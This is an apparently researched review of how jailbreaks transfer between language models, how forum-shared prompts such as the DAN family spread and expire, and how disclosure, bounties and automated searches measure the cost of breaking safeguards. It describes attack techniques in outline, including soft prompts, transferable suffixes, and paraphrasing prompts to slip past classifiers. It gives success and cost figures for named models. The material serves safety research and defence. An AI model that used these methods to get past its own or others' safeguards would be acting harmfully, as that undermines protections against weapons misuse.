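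Experiments with several kinds of model gave the same pattern. One used ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Universal changes to the pixels worked about as well on new classifiers as on the ones they were made for, while changes to the internal layers mostly failed to transfer. The earliest layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there.

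For language models, the researchers optimised "soft prompts", sequences of 80 activation vectors that don't correspond to any words. These broke the models they were made for, though unreliably, and rarely affected other models of the same width. Text suffixes did transfer between vision-language models. The researchers made each suffix on two models and tested it on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared the same language model.

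Representation attacks did transfer when the models' internal coordinates matched. The team fine-tuned a small Llama model on three datasets and saved 13 versions along the way. Soft prompts made for one version often worked just as well on others. The average cosine similarity of the activations, where 1 means they point the same way, was above 0.9 between any two of these versions and below 0.05 between independently developed models.

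A second measure of similarity, which ignores rotations, was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions but also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independently developed models. If the theory is right, only the first measure should matter for soft prompts, because models can organise information identically and still use different coordinates. The neighbour overlap that Angell and colleagues measured also ignores rotations, so it is a sensible predictor for text jailbreaks but probably a poor one for soft prompts.

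Why images should count as representation attacks is less obvious. Any of these models can take an image as input, and the proof would predict perfect transfer between two models that respond identically to images. Gupta and colleagues argue that the language model's native input is text, and that an image reaches it through the connector, only as a disturbance of its activations. Their evidence is that no two models they compared had similar image representations just after the connector. When they bypassed the connector and optimised the image's representation against the language model alone, the attacks transferred.

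So the connector probably explains much of the failure, at least in models built this way. Gupta and colleagues did not test models that process images and text together from the start, although other researchers had also failed to transfer image jailbreaks between some of those. The optimiser's freedom could also explain the failure, in which case better-constrained searches should find images that transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reports a single image that averaged 32% success on commercial models, although some of those models often gave harmful answers without it. The 2024 result is therefore good evidence that transferable images are hard to find by the standard method, but weaker evidence that they are rare.

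### Using transfer as a defence

Defenders can also use transfer. If a jailbreak aimed at a large model tends to work on small ones, a service can test each prompt on a small model first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, using "draft" models of about 125 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the models they protect. The draft model writes 20 answers to a prompt, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, checks each one. If the classifier flags at least four answers (more than 15%), the system blocks the prompt before it reaches the large model.

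Even a few unsafe answers out of 20 from the small model are suspicious, because ordinary prompts almost never led to an unsafe draft. The jailbreak therefore doesn't have to work on the small model every time. Some of the unsafe answers may not reflect transfer, since a tiny model with little or no refusal training will often continue a harmful request without any jailbreak, but this makes no difference to the defender.

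Cai and colleagues compared the draft system with running the same classifier on prompts alone and on the large model's finished answers. Checking prompts alone is fast, but the share of attacks that got through was 32.4% lower on average when the draft system used the better draft model. Finished answers give the classifier more information than prompts do, but the draft system still let through 17.4% fewer attacks on average than checking those answers. This second figure varied widely between attacks and models, with a standard deviation of 45%, so the draft system did worse in some cases.

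The draft system took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for checking the prompt alone. Waiting for the large model's answer took up to 334 seconds on the team's hardware. All three methods accepted about 98% of harmless prompts. For a service with a billion messages a day, rejecting the other 2% would block about 20 million harmless messages, so none of the methods would be usable at these settings as the only check on ordinary traffic.

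The draft system helped more against attacks that transferred well. Suffixes made with the 2023 method transferred to some small models up to 88% of the time, and the system cut their success by 57% compared with checking prompts alone. AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, mostly transferred less than 20% of the time, and its success fell by only 7.7%. The defence is therefore strongest against attacks that exploit common weaknesses and could spread across many models, but offers little protection against an attack that depends on the details of the large model.

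An attacker who knows about the draft model could look for a prompt that affects only the large one. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, but they didn't test it. The AutoDAN results suggest that such prompts aren't rare even when nobody is looking for them. However, a prompt tailored to one large model in this way may also be less likely to work on others.

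### Predicting where a new attack will work

A developer who has the text of a new jailbreak can test it on their own model. Predicting whether an attack will transfer is useful when testing isn't possible, for example because the finder has kept the text confidential or because a government wants to know how many services are exposed. The prediction depends first on the type of attack. A text jailbreak could affect any developer's model, while an optimised image or soft prompt probably affects only the model it was made for and fine-tuned copies of that model.

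A text jailbreak is most likely to transfer to models that resemble the one it was found on, including other companies' models that have learned from that model's answers. A jailbreak that works nearly every time on the original model is a greater risk to other models than one that works occasionally. The topic of the request it was made for matters much less. Developers could compare their own model's activations with those of any open model, then focus their red-teaming on attacks found on the closest matches.

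These experiments do not give the probability that a particular jailbreak will work on a particular commercial service. The measurements come from open models of at most 72 billion parameters, most of them from 2024 or earlier, and the predictors only rank attacks or models. The experiments also cover only how models respond once a prompt reaches them, and did not measure whether different developers' safety classifiers share weaknesses as their models do.

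## Observed spread and lifetime of shared attacks

Laboratory tests can show that a jailbreak works on several models, but the amount of misuse also depends on how many people get it and how long it keeps working. To investigate this, researchers have studied the forums where people trade jailbreaks. They have fairly good records of what people posted but know much less about what anyone did with the posts.

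### Jailbreaks on forums in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. Users of those platforms had labelled 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% shared only one, but occasional posting is normal on such forums. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), the 89,346 people who posted on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum averaged 1.53 posts each. Shen and colleagues did find 28 accounts that kept revising and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The busiest, on Discord, shared 36 in 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

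Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine members. On average, these came from two accounts and lasted 42 days from first post to last, while the 11 larger families involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Some of the difference in lifetime is expected, because a family with more posts is more likely to include a late one. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the prompts that work and drop the rest.

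Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. The oldest large family, built around a character called DAN ("do anything now"), appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023 and had spread to other forums by 9 February. New versions stopped appearing after October, possibly because OpenAI kept blocking them.

The team tested five prompts from each large family by combining them with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade. It also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families. The table shows the share of questions that each of three successive versions of GPT-3.5 answered.

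| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | Question alone | Large families, average prompt | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average prompt | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The first column is high because the questions included requests for legal opinions and campaign emails, which GPT-3.5 often answered even without a jailbreak. On questions about illegal activity, the March version answered 5.3% without a jailbreak, 52% with the average prompt from a large family and 100% with the best one. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On Google's PaLM 2, the average prompt raised the share of questions answered only from 52.8% to 55.5%, but the best raised it to 91%.

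Popular prompts were only slightly more effective than obscure ones. A developer who tracks only the most widely copied jailbreaks would therefore miss others that work nearly as well.

Between June and November, most of the prompts stopped working. The November version was less likely to answer a forbidden question after a typical jailbreak than without one. After some of the prompts that no longer worked, it refused even to add 1 and 1. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, which must have reacted to the wording of the jailbreak rather than to the question.

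These dates give a rough exposure window. If someone posted a prompt in early February, and it still worked on the June version but not on the November one, its window was between four and nine months. The true window would be longer if the author had used the prompt privately first, or for anyone who kept using an old version. The team ran some prompts from December on the March version, so OpenAI must still have been offering that version to programmers nine months after its release.

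### How the prompts changed

Some prompts that forum users call jailbreaks are not universal. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) relabelled 2,674 prompts from the dataset that Shen and colleagues had started, and kept only about a third as universal jailbreaks. They discarded 1,036 prompts from one website, FlowGPT, most of them long role-play stories meant to produce sexual content. Shen and colleagues had reported that websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreaks from September 2023 onwards, up from less than 40% in earlier months. FlowGPT was the largest of those websites, so part of that increase may reflect the popularity of role-play.

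Piet and colleagues also tested how quickly jailbreaks change. They trained a detector on the first month of their 2023 data and did not update it for nine months. Over that time, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, reduced the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%. At that setting, the detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000. Retraining with human labels did no better.

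Piet and colleagues conclude that universal jailbreaks evolve slowly enough for a detector to keep up. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it seem, because they simulated how people used the jailbreaks. The team assumed that half of users pick a jailbreak in proportion to its total votes and half in proportion to the votes it is currently gaining. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the data were repeats of 76 texts from the website JailbreakChat, each with a different harmful request attached. A detector that has learned one of these texts will easily recognise it again. The team also dated each jailbreak from the day its votes peaked, so the data can't show how people used it before it became popular.

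More recent collections are smaller or less detailed. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) gathered 198 distinct prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, 43% of them from Discord and 31% from Reddit. The team rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and tested the rewrites on nine commercial models, where 2.0% of attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

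These rates are far below those of 2023, but the models, questions and judges were all different, and some of the 71 rewritings may have broken prompts that worked. An average of 2.0% could also come from four of the 198 prompts working every time. Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to retest each prompt after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, which would measure exposure windows directly, but the published results cover only one point in time.

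*JailMeter* (2026) gives some evidence of how well published attacks keep working on newer models. It reran 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models generally resisted them better, especially when compared with older models in the same family. Large models were sometimes easier to break with complicated prompts because they follow complicated instructions better.

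It is less clear whether attackers are becoming more sophisticated in response. The prompts that Shen and colleagues collected grew longer during 2023, with peaks in the months when OpenAI released updates, but length had no clear effect on success. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) finds that jailbreaks in real conversations are not much more complex than ordinary messages and have not become more complex over time. The paper presents this as a sign that safeguards are winning, but the most skilled attackers may not leave their conversations where researchers can collect them.

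### Posts and users

Some groups deliberately keep their prompts private. One large family in the 2023 data took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found comments asking members not to repost the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The team found its Discord servers through a public directory, so it would have missed any that weren't listed. Only three of the tested prompts from small families still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version of GPT-3.5, and two of those came from Discord. Developers may be slower to block prompts they can't see, but three prompts are too few to show this.

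Other groups share techniques without posting them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans. Such training would not show up in a collection of forum posts.

Even for public prompts, the number of posts is a poor measure of use, because a post can have one reader or a million. Piet and colleagues came closer to measuring use by searching for jailbreaks among real messages sent to a free public chatbot. They ran each message through another model, read the roughly 1,200 that drew toxic answers, and found 54 jailbreaks. They kept 19,650 messages as harmless, so jailbreaks made up about 0.3% of the two groups combined. The search would have missed any jailbreak that failed on the second model, and users of a free research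 chatbot may not be typical. Still, 0.3% is thousands of times more than the one message in a million assumed in the earlier example of a shared attack. That example concerned one attack, though, and the 54 jailbreaks may have been many different ones.

Field data also can't show how many people would have failed without the shared attack. Suppose 1,000 people get dangerous help with a posted jailbreak. If 900 of them could have written one themselves, publishing it made a difference to only 100. The forum studies can't separate the two groups, and some of the people they count may not have needed a jailbreak, since GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the 2023 test questions without one. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people with varied expertise tried to create jailbreaks. A similar experiment could estimate how many people depend on a shared attack by giving half the participants a working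 prompt and comparing how many in each half succeed.

### Software flaws before and after disclosure

Computer security has better data on what happens when a secret attack becomes public. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw for which the vendor has not released a fix. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of the security company Symantec measured how long attackers use such flaws. They took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and searched old records from customers' computers to see when those files first appeared. According to eWeek, the records came from 11 million systems whose owners had agreed to share data.

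The search found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) notes that 11 of these were not previously known to have been exploited before disclosure. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average and ranged from 19 days to 30 months. The Register (2012) reported that the number of attacks on a flaw rose up to 100,000-fold after disclosure.

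This is the closest thing to a measurement of how quickly traffic can change once an attack becomes public. An analyst who predicted the number of future attacks from the months before disclosure could have been wrong by a factor of 100,000, though that was the largest increase the researchers saw and not a typical one. The method finds only flaws that somebody eventually disclosed, so it misses any that attackers are still keeping secret.

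Most attacks on a flaw may therefore come after it is disclosed, even if it was secret for much longer. In a hypothetical case where attackers use a flaw once a day for 312 days in secret, then 1,000 times a day in the month after disclosure, 99% of the attacks happen in that month. Each secret attack may do more damage, though, since people who hold a valuable secret tend to choose their targets carefully.

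Secrecy protects people only if nobody else finds the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied how long zero-day flaws survive and how often two groups discover the same one. Motherboard reported the second result under the headline *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. A finder who stays silent leaves most other attackers without the flaw if rediscovery is rare, but mainly delays the repair if it is common.

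Nobody appears to have measured how often different people independently find the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. For models like those, the rate of rediscovery may hardly matter, because a second person has plenty of other jailbreaks to find.

Jailbreaks differ from software vulnerabilities mainly in how they are fixed. A software patch usually corrects a specific mistake in the code, but it protects only the machines on which someone installs it. A chatbot runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can block an attack for every user at once. The exceptions are old versions that are still available and open models, which people can keep running on their own machines. But a jailbreak has no faulty line of code to correct, so the developer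 has to train the model or a classifier to recognise the attack, and hope that it also recognises reworded versions without refusing too many harmless messages.

OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard stopped people who pasted shared prompts unchanged, which probably prevented a good deal of misuse, but it did not remove the weakness those prompts exploited. When Shen and colleagues altered 10% of the words in the most effective prompt, its success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Automatic paraphrasing by another language model raised it to about 70%. They typically needed fewer than ten variants to find one that succeeded more often than the original.

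### How developers shorten the exposure window

The developer first has to notice the attack. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that tests whether an attack is universal. When a message draws a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request with ten different ones and checks how many kinds of harm appear in the new answers. A narrow jailbreak will usually fail or keep producing the original answer, while a universal one produces many kinds of harm. The monitor missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, more than the weekly retrained detector did, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the detector missed. It also flagged up to 1% of harmless messages, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts.

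The next step is to block the attack along with its likely variants. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer can do this after seeing a few examples. They used six known attack strategies against three models, each with a safety classifier that screened inputs. After observing a successful attack, they had a language model write up to 1,000 variants of it that made other harmful requests, and used these to update the defence.

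Of five methods, retraining the classifier on the imitations worked best. With a single example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. For variants the classifier had not seen, such as requests in a different code, the reduction was more than 15-fold. The imitations were essential, since attacks across both groups still succeeded about 12% of the time without them, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy. The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless messages than before.

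A simpler method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also worked well on attacks of the kind it had seen, but lost much more of its effect on the variants. The 15-fold reduction is the more relevant figure because an attacker who knows that a jailbreak has stopped working will try variants. That reduction may not be enough against someone who can keep trying. If an attack originally worked 60% of the time, a 15-fold cut leaves 4%, and 20 independent attempts would still have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer would also need to ban people who try repeatedly.

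Peng and colleagues made the unseen variants themselves, before they knew how the defences would respond. They warn that attackers who know the method might design attacks around it. They also assume the developer can recognise harmful answers after sending them, and note that a fast response is of little use if a single answer can cause great harm.

Later work supports the general approach. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tests a classifier that flags unfamiliar inputs and is retrained on them. The standard classifier, Llama Guard, blocked as few as 12% of attacks from methods it had not been trained on. AdaptiveGuard typically blocked all of them after two updates, while Llama Guard needed four with the same retraining. Attackers can also target automatic updates. *Rapid Poison* (2026) examines how someone could plant misleading examples so that retraining makes a classifier worse.

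These studies count examples and updates, not hours, so they don't show how long a system stays exposed. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer patches its system every 24 hours. They argue that an attacker might get only a few answers from a universal jailbreak in that time, since most of the attacker's effort would go into the project itself. But a red-teamer could run through every test request before the next patch, which would make patching look less useful than it is. Clymer and colleagues suggest making many variations of any jailbreak the red-teamers find, giving each red-teamer a different variation, and measuring how well the patches work.

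### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

Developers can respond sooner if the people who find jailbreaks tell them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that reporting jailbreaks is unnecessarily hard. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. However, they describe each company's reporting arrangements in enough detail for readers to check.

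By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only if the finder has been accepted into a programme and has signed a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, participants need its consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Anthropic also has an unpaid programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, which is open to anyone and requires no such agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes.

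In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to the email address SpaceXAI provides for reports about its models. He described a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Results from Peng and colleagues support this claim for known types of attack, but nobody has shown that the approach works as well against a new type on a live service.

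A person who reports a transferable jailbreak to one company under a non-disclosure agreement may not be free to warn the others, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the agreements unclear on this point. The jailbreaks that threaten the most services are therefore the hardest to report to everyone affected. Independent buyers of jailbreaks can partly solve this problem. One of them, 0DIN, gives a higher score in its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* to techniques that work on several companies' models.

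In July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to be withholding a technique that works on all models. No independent confirmation appears to have been published. Outsiders can't test a technique they haven't seen, so the lack of public evidence is expected whether or not the claim is true. If it is true, the exposure window has already opened for every developer, and its length depends on whether the finder reports the technique, somebody leaks it, or another person discovers it.

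Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept such reports, warn all affected companies at once and let the finder publish after a limited period. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done this for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but it works only if developers choose to take part. The proposed clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks. Outsiders generally can't see those times now, so they have to use old versions of a model, as with GPT-3.5, to guess how long it was exposed.

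## Measured costs of finding a universal jailbreak

The time and money needed to find a universal jailbreak are easier to measure than exposure windows, because a developer can pay people to attack a model and record how long they take. The results so far vary widely. Government experts broke one model in ten minutes. Bounty hunters spent more than 1,700 hours on another without fully breaking it, and an automated search found dozens of universal jailbreaks in a third for about $58 each. Some of these models have much stronger safeguards than others, but the testers also differed in their skills, tools and what they counted as a success.

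### Anthropic's bounties and public demo

In each of the three campaigns below, Anthropic offered prizes for a universal jailbreak of a Claude model with safety classifiers.

| | Prototype bounty (published January 2025) | Public demo (February 2025) | Production system bounty (published January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 | – |
| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 | 8 |
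| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Largest prize | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 | – |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, including professors, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic told them how the system worked and usually let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. To pass, an answer needed at least half the harmful detail that an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions.

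The "more than 3,000 hours" that Anthropic quotes for this test is at the low end of its estimate. The company counted the time slots in which each participant used the system and calibrated the total against the hours participants reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Using 4,720 hours instead of 3,000 lowers the upper limit on the discovery rate from one per 1,000 hours to one per 1,600. Anthropic warns that participants may have overstated their hours, in which case the true limit is higher.

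One report did seem to answer all ten questions. Its author benefited from a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count this against the classifiers, but a real attacker could also use such a bug.

Nine other reports succeeded on at least seven questions. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions also exposes a gap. Anthropic's reason was that a novice building a weapon would need reliable help at many steps. Its rough model assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. At that rate, the chance of detailed answers at all ten steps of a project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But someone who needs help with only two steps would get it 36% of the time, so Willison's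 objection is a good one when attackers already know most of what they need.

The nine reports may also overstate how much useful help the participants got. Many of the best ones exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was almost harmless or by producing answers that scored points through their length. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five questions. Only four reports passed on the hardest question and more than 30 passed on the easiest, so a campaign with ten questions like the easiest one might well have recorded a universal jailbreak.

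The prototype's security also depended on a refusal rate that no developer could accept. It blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic.

In the Anthropic demo, anyone could attack a model whose classifiers covered chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. A criminal would have no such grader and would face a developer who could update the classifiers. The reported number of participants, 339, equals the number who passed the first question, so it probably leaves out people who never passed any.

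One discovery in 3,700 hours is compatible with a wide range of discovery rates, with a 95% confidence interval from about one per 660 hours to one per 150,000 hours. The demo therefore doesn't show that its system was easier to break than the prototype, even though only the demo had a winner.

In Schechter's terms, the demo system's cost to break was at most $20,000, because someone broke it for a prize of that size. The labour that went into the contest was worth much more. An attacker paying a hypothetical $100 an hour for the demo's 3,700 hours would spend $370,000. Contests cost the organiser less because most participants win nothing. The demo's $55,000 in prizes came to about $15 per participant hour, and the prototype's $95,000 came to about $20.

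### Discovery rates and minimum times

For its January 2026 study, Anthropic ran separate campaigns against four designs. The previous-generation system had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs alone. The exchange classifier replaced both with a single classifier that evaluates the answer together with the question, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. The two-stage system sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that requires more compute. In the production system, the first stage uses the protected model's activations, so it requires almost no extra compute.

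The campaigns differed in size, so Anthropic compared the systems mainly by their discovery rates. It defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answers at least six of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The discovery rate is

(high-risk vulnerabilities found) / (thousands of queries sent).

| System | Queries sent | High-risk vulnerabilities | Discovery rate | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
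|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The production system has the lowest discovery rate. Its classifiers need only 3.5% as much computation as the last generation's, and it refuses about one ordinary query in 2,000. It is much more practical than the prototype, but the evidence that it is more secure is thin because there were so few finds. At the last generation's discovery rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 finds on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence is better for the three newer systems together, which had eight finds when 18 or 19 would be expected at the old rate. Some of that difference could still come from changes in the prizes, questions and protected models between campaigns.

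Counting queries instead of hours can also be misleading. If participants start using scripts to send thousands of nearly identical messages, the discovery rate per query falls even though the system is no harder to break. The production campaign averaged about 114 queries an hour, far more than a person would write by hand while thinking about each one.

No participant fully broke the production system, so by the 3/n rule the rate of fully universal jailbreaks is probably at most one per 66,000 queries, or one per 580 hours. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability, which raises the numerator from 3 to 4.74 and makes the limit for such vulnerabilities one per 370 hours. That attack got answers to six or seven of the eight questions, so it would probably count as universal by FAR.AI's standard.

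Anthropic's other measure is the minimum discovery time, the hours reported by the fastest successful participant. For the production system it was 30 hours, the longest of the four. Systems with few finds tend to look stronger on this measure. If successful searches take 30 hours on average and the discovery rate is constant, the fastest of 13 searches will take 2.3 hours on average, compared with 30 for a single search. The system with 13 finds would therefore look much weaker even if its jailbreaks were just as hard to find. Anthropic prefers the discovery rate because it expects the minimum time to depend heavily on how much red-teaming each system received.

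The 30-hour figure also excludes the time of everyone who failed. All participants together spent 1,736 hours to produce that one jailbreak, 58 times the finder's own time. If an attacker hired one participant at random for 30 hours, that person would most likely not find one. The total is the better guide to how often a group of similar people will succeed, while the finder's time shows how quickly a talented individual can.

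### Ten minutes and seven hours

Specialists at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The results cover two years of testing, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden requests almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

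Anthropic's bounties and AISI's tests suggest opposite conclusions about whether modern safeguards hold. But most of Anthropic's participants lacked the specialist expertise of AISI's testers and of the experts outside the bounty programme who broke Anthropic's two-stage system.

AISI's best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, and warns that the jailbreaks' success rates may not show how dangerous the answers are in practice.

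The 40-fold increase compares two different tasks, so it doesn't measure how much harder it became to invent a jailbreak. Against the earlier system, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, but the later system required a new attack. The ten minutes are therefore closer to the time needed to copy a jailbreak than to the time needed to discover one. The later developer had at least closed off that easy route, which greatly affects how many people can break a model. To learn how much harder invention had become, AISI would also need to know how long the public weakness took to discover.

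Two systems are also too few to establish a trend. AISI found that some very recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that the same model was often much easier to break on requests outside biology. Open models were especially easy to attack, because anyone who runs a copy can switch off the classifiers and easily remove its refusal training.

More capable models don't necessarily have stronger safeguards. AISI and the security company Gray Swan compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The knowledge scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences.

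### Prices from FAR.AI's automated search

FAR.AI's leaderboard compares companies by attacking all their models in the same way. Timm and colleagues built attacks from 67 known techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They chose 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced red-teamer choose another 500. None of these attacks adapts to the target model, and the red-teamer didn't tailor the 500 to any one model.

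The researchers collected 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so they filtered the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for any domain where it worked on at least four. They then kept it only if it worked on at least half of 24 new requests. Finally, they tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests, where each attack had to reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

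The tests took place in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. The table gives the results for each company's newest model. The cost shown is the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
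| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

No universal jailbreaks were found for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 either. The newer Grok model was not consistently safer than the older one. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did the same or worse in the other four domains.

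Expertise made a large difference where the safeguards were weak. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert-guided ones were universal in at least one domain. The expert and the random search did best on the same models and domains, with a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues think the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding different ones.

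The $58 is an average over many finds. At that price, the 63 finds imply a total of about $3,700. A criminal needs only one jailbreak, though, so the team also estimated the cost of finding the first. They imagined an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise tests it on 103 requests to make sure it is universal. Slightly simplified, the expected cost is

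c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (V / W) · R,

where c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that pass the first test, V is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R is a correction for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are less useful to a searcher than ten different ideas. To take invented numbers, suppose an attempt costs $0.10, 10% of candidates pass the first test, 50 out of 1,000 pass both, and R is 1.5. The attacker then spends $1.75 on each candidate, needs 20 candidates before allowing for duplicates, and pays about $53 in total.

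By this method, finding the first universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs from $102 in the chemical domain to $206 in hacking. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either model.

The automatic grader may explain part of the biology result. Human reviewers checked 600 answers and found that it had missed about 24% of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes from every jailbreak, even one that worked every time in biology would score only 67%, below the 75% needed. The grader can't miss that many for every jailbreak, since Grok 4.3 had ten universal ones in biology. Still, finding no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in hacking, where the grader missed only 11%. Much of the difference is likely to be real, because in AISI's experience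 biology has some of the strongest defences.

The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI are more convincing because the reviewers read 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks, so the grader missed none in that sample.

### What the $14,200 means

If no candidate succeeds, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then replace W with 3, the usual upper limit when a search finds nothing, to get a finite cost.

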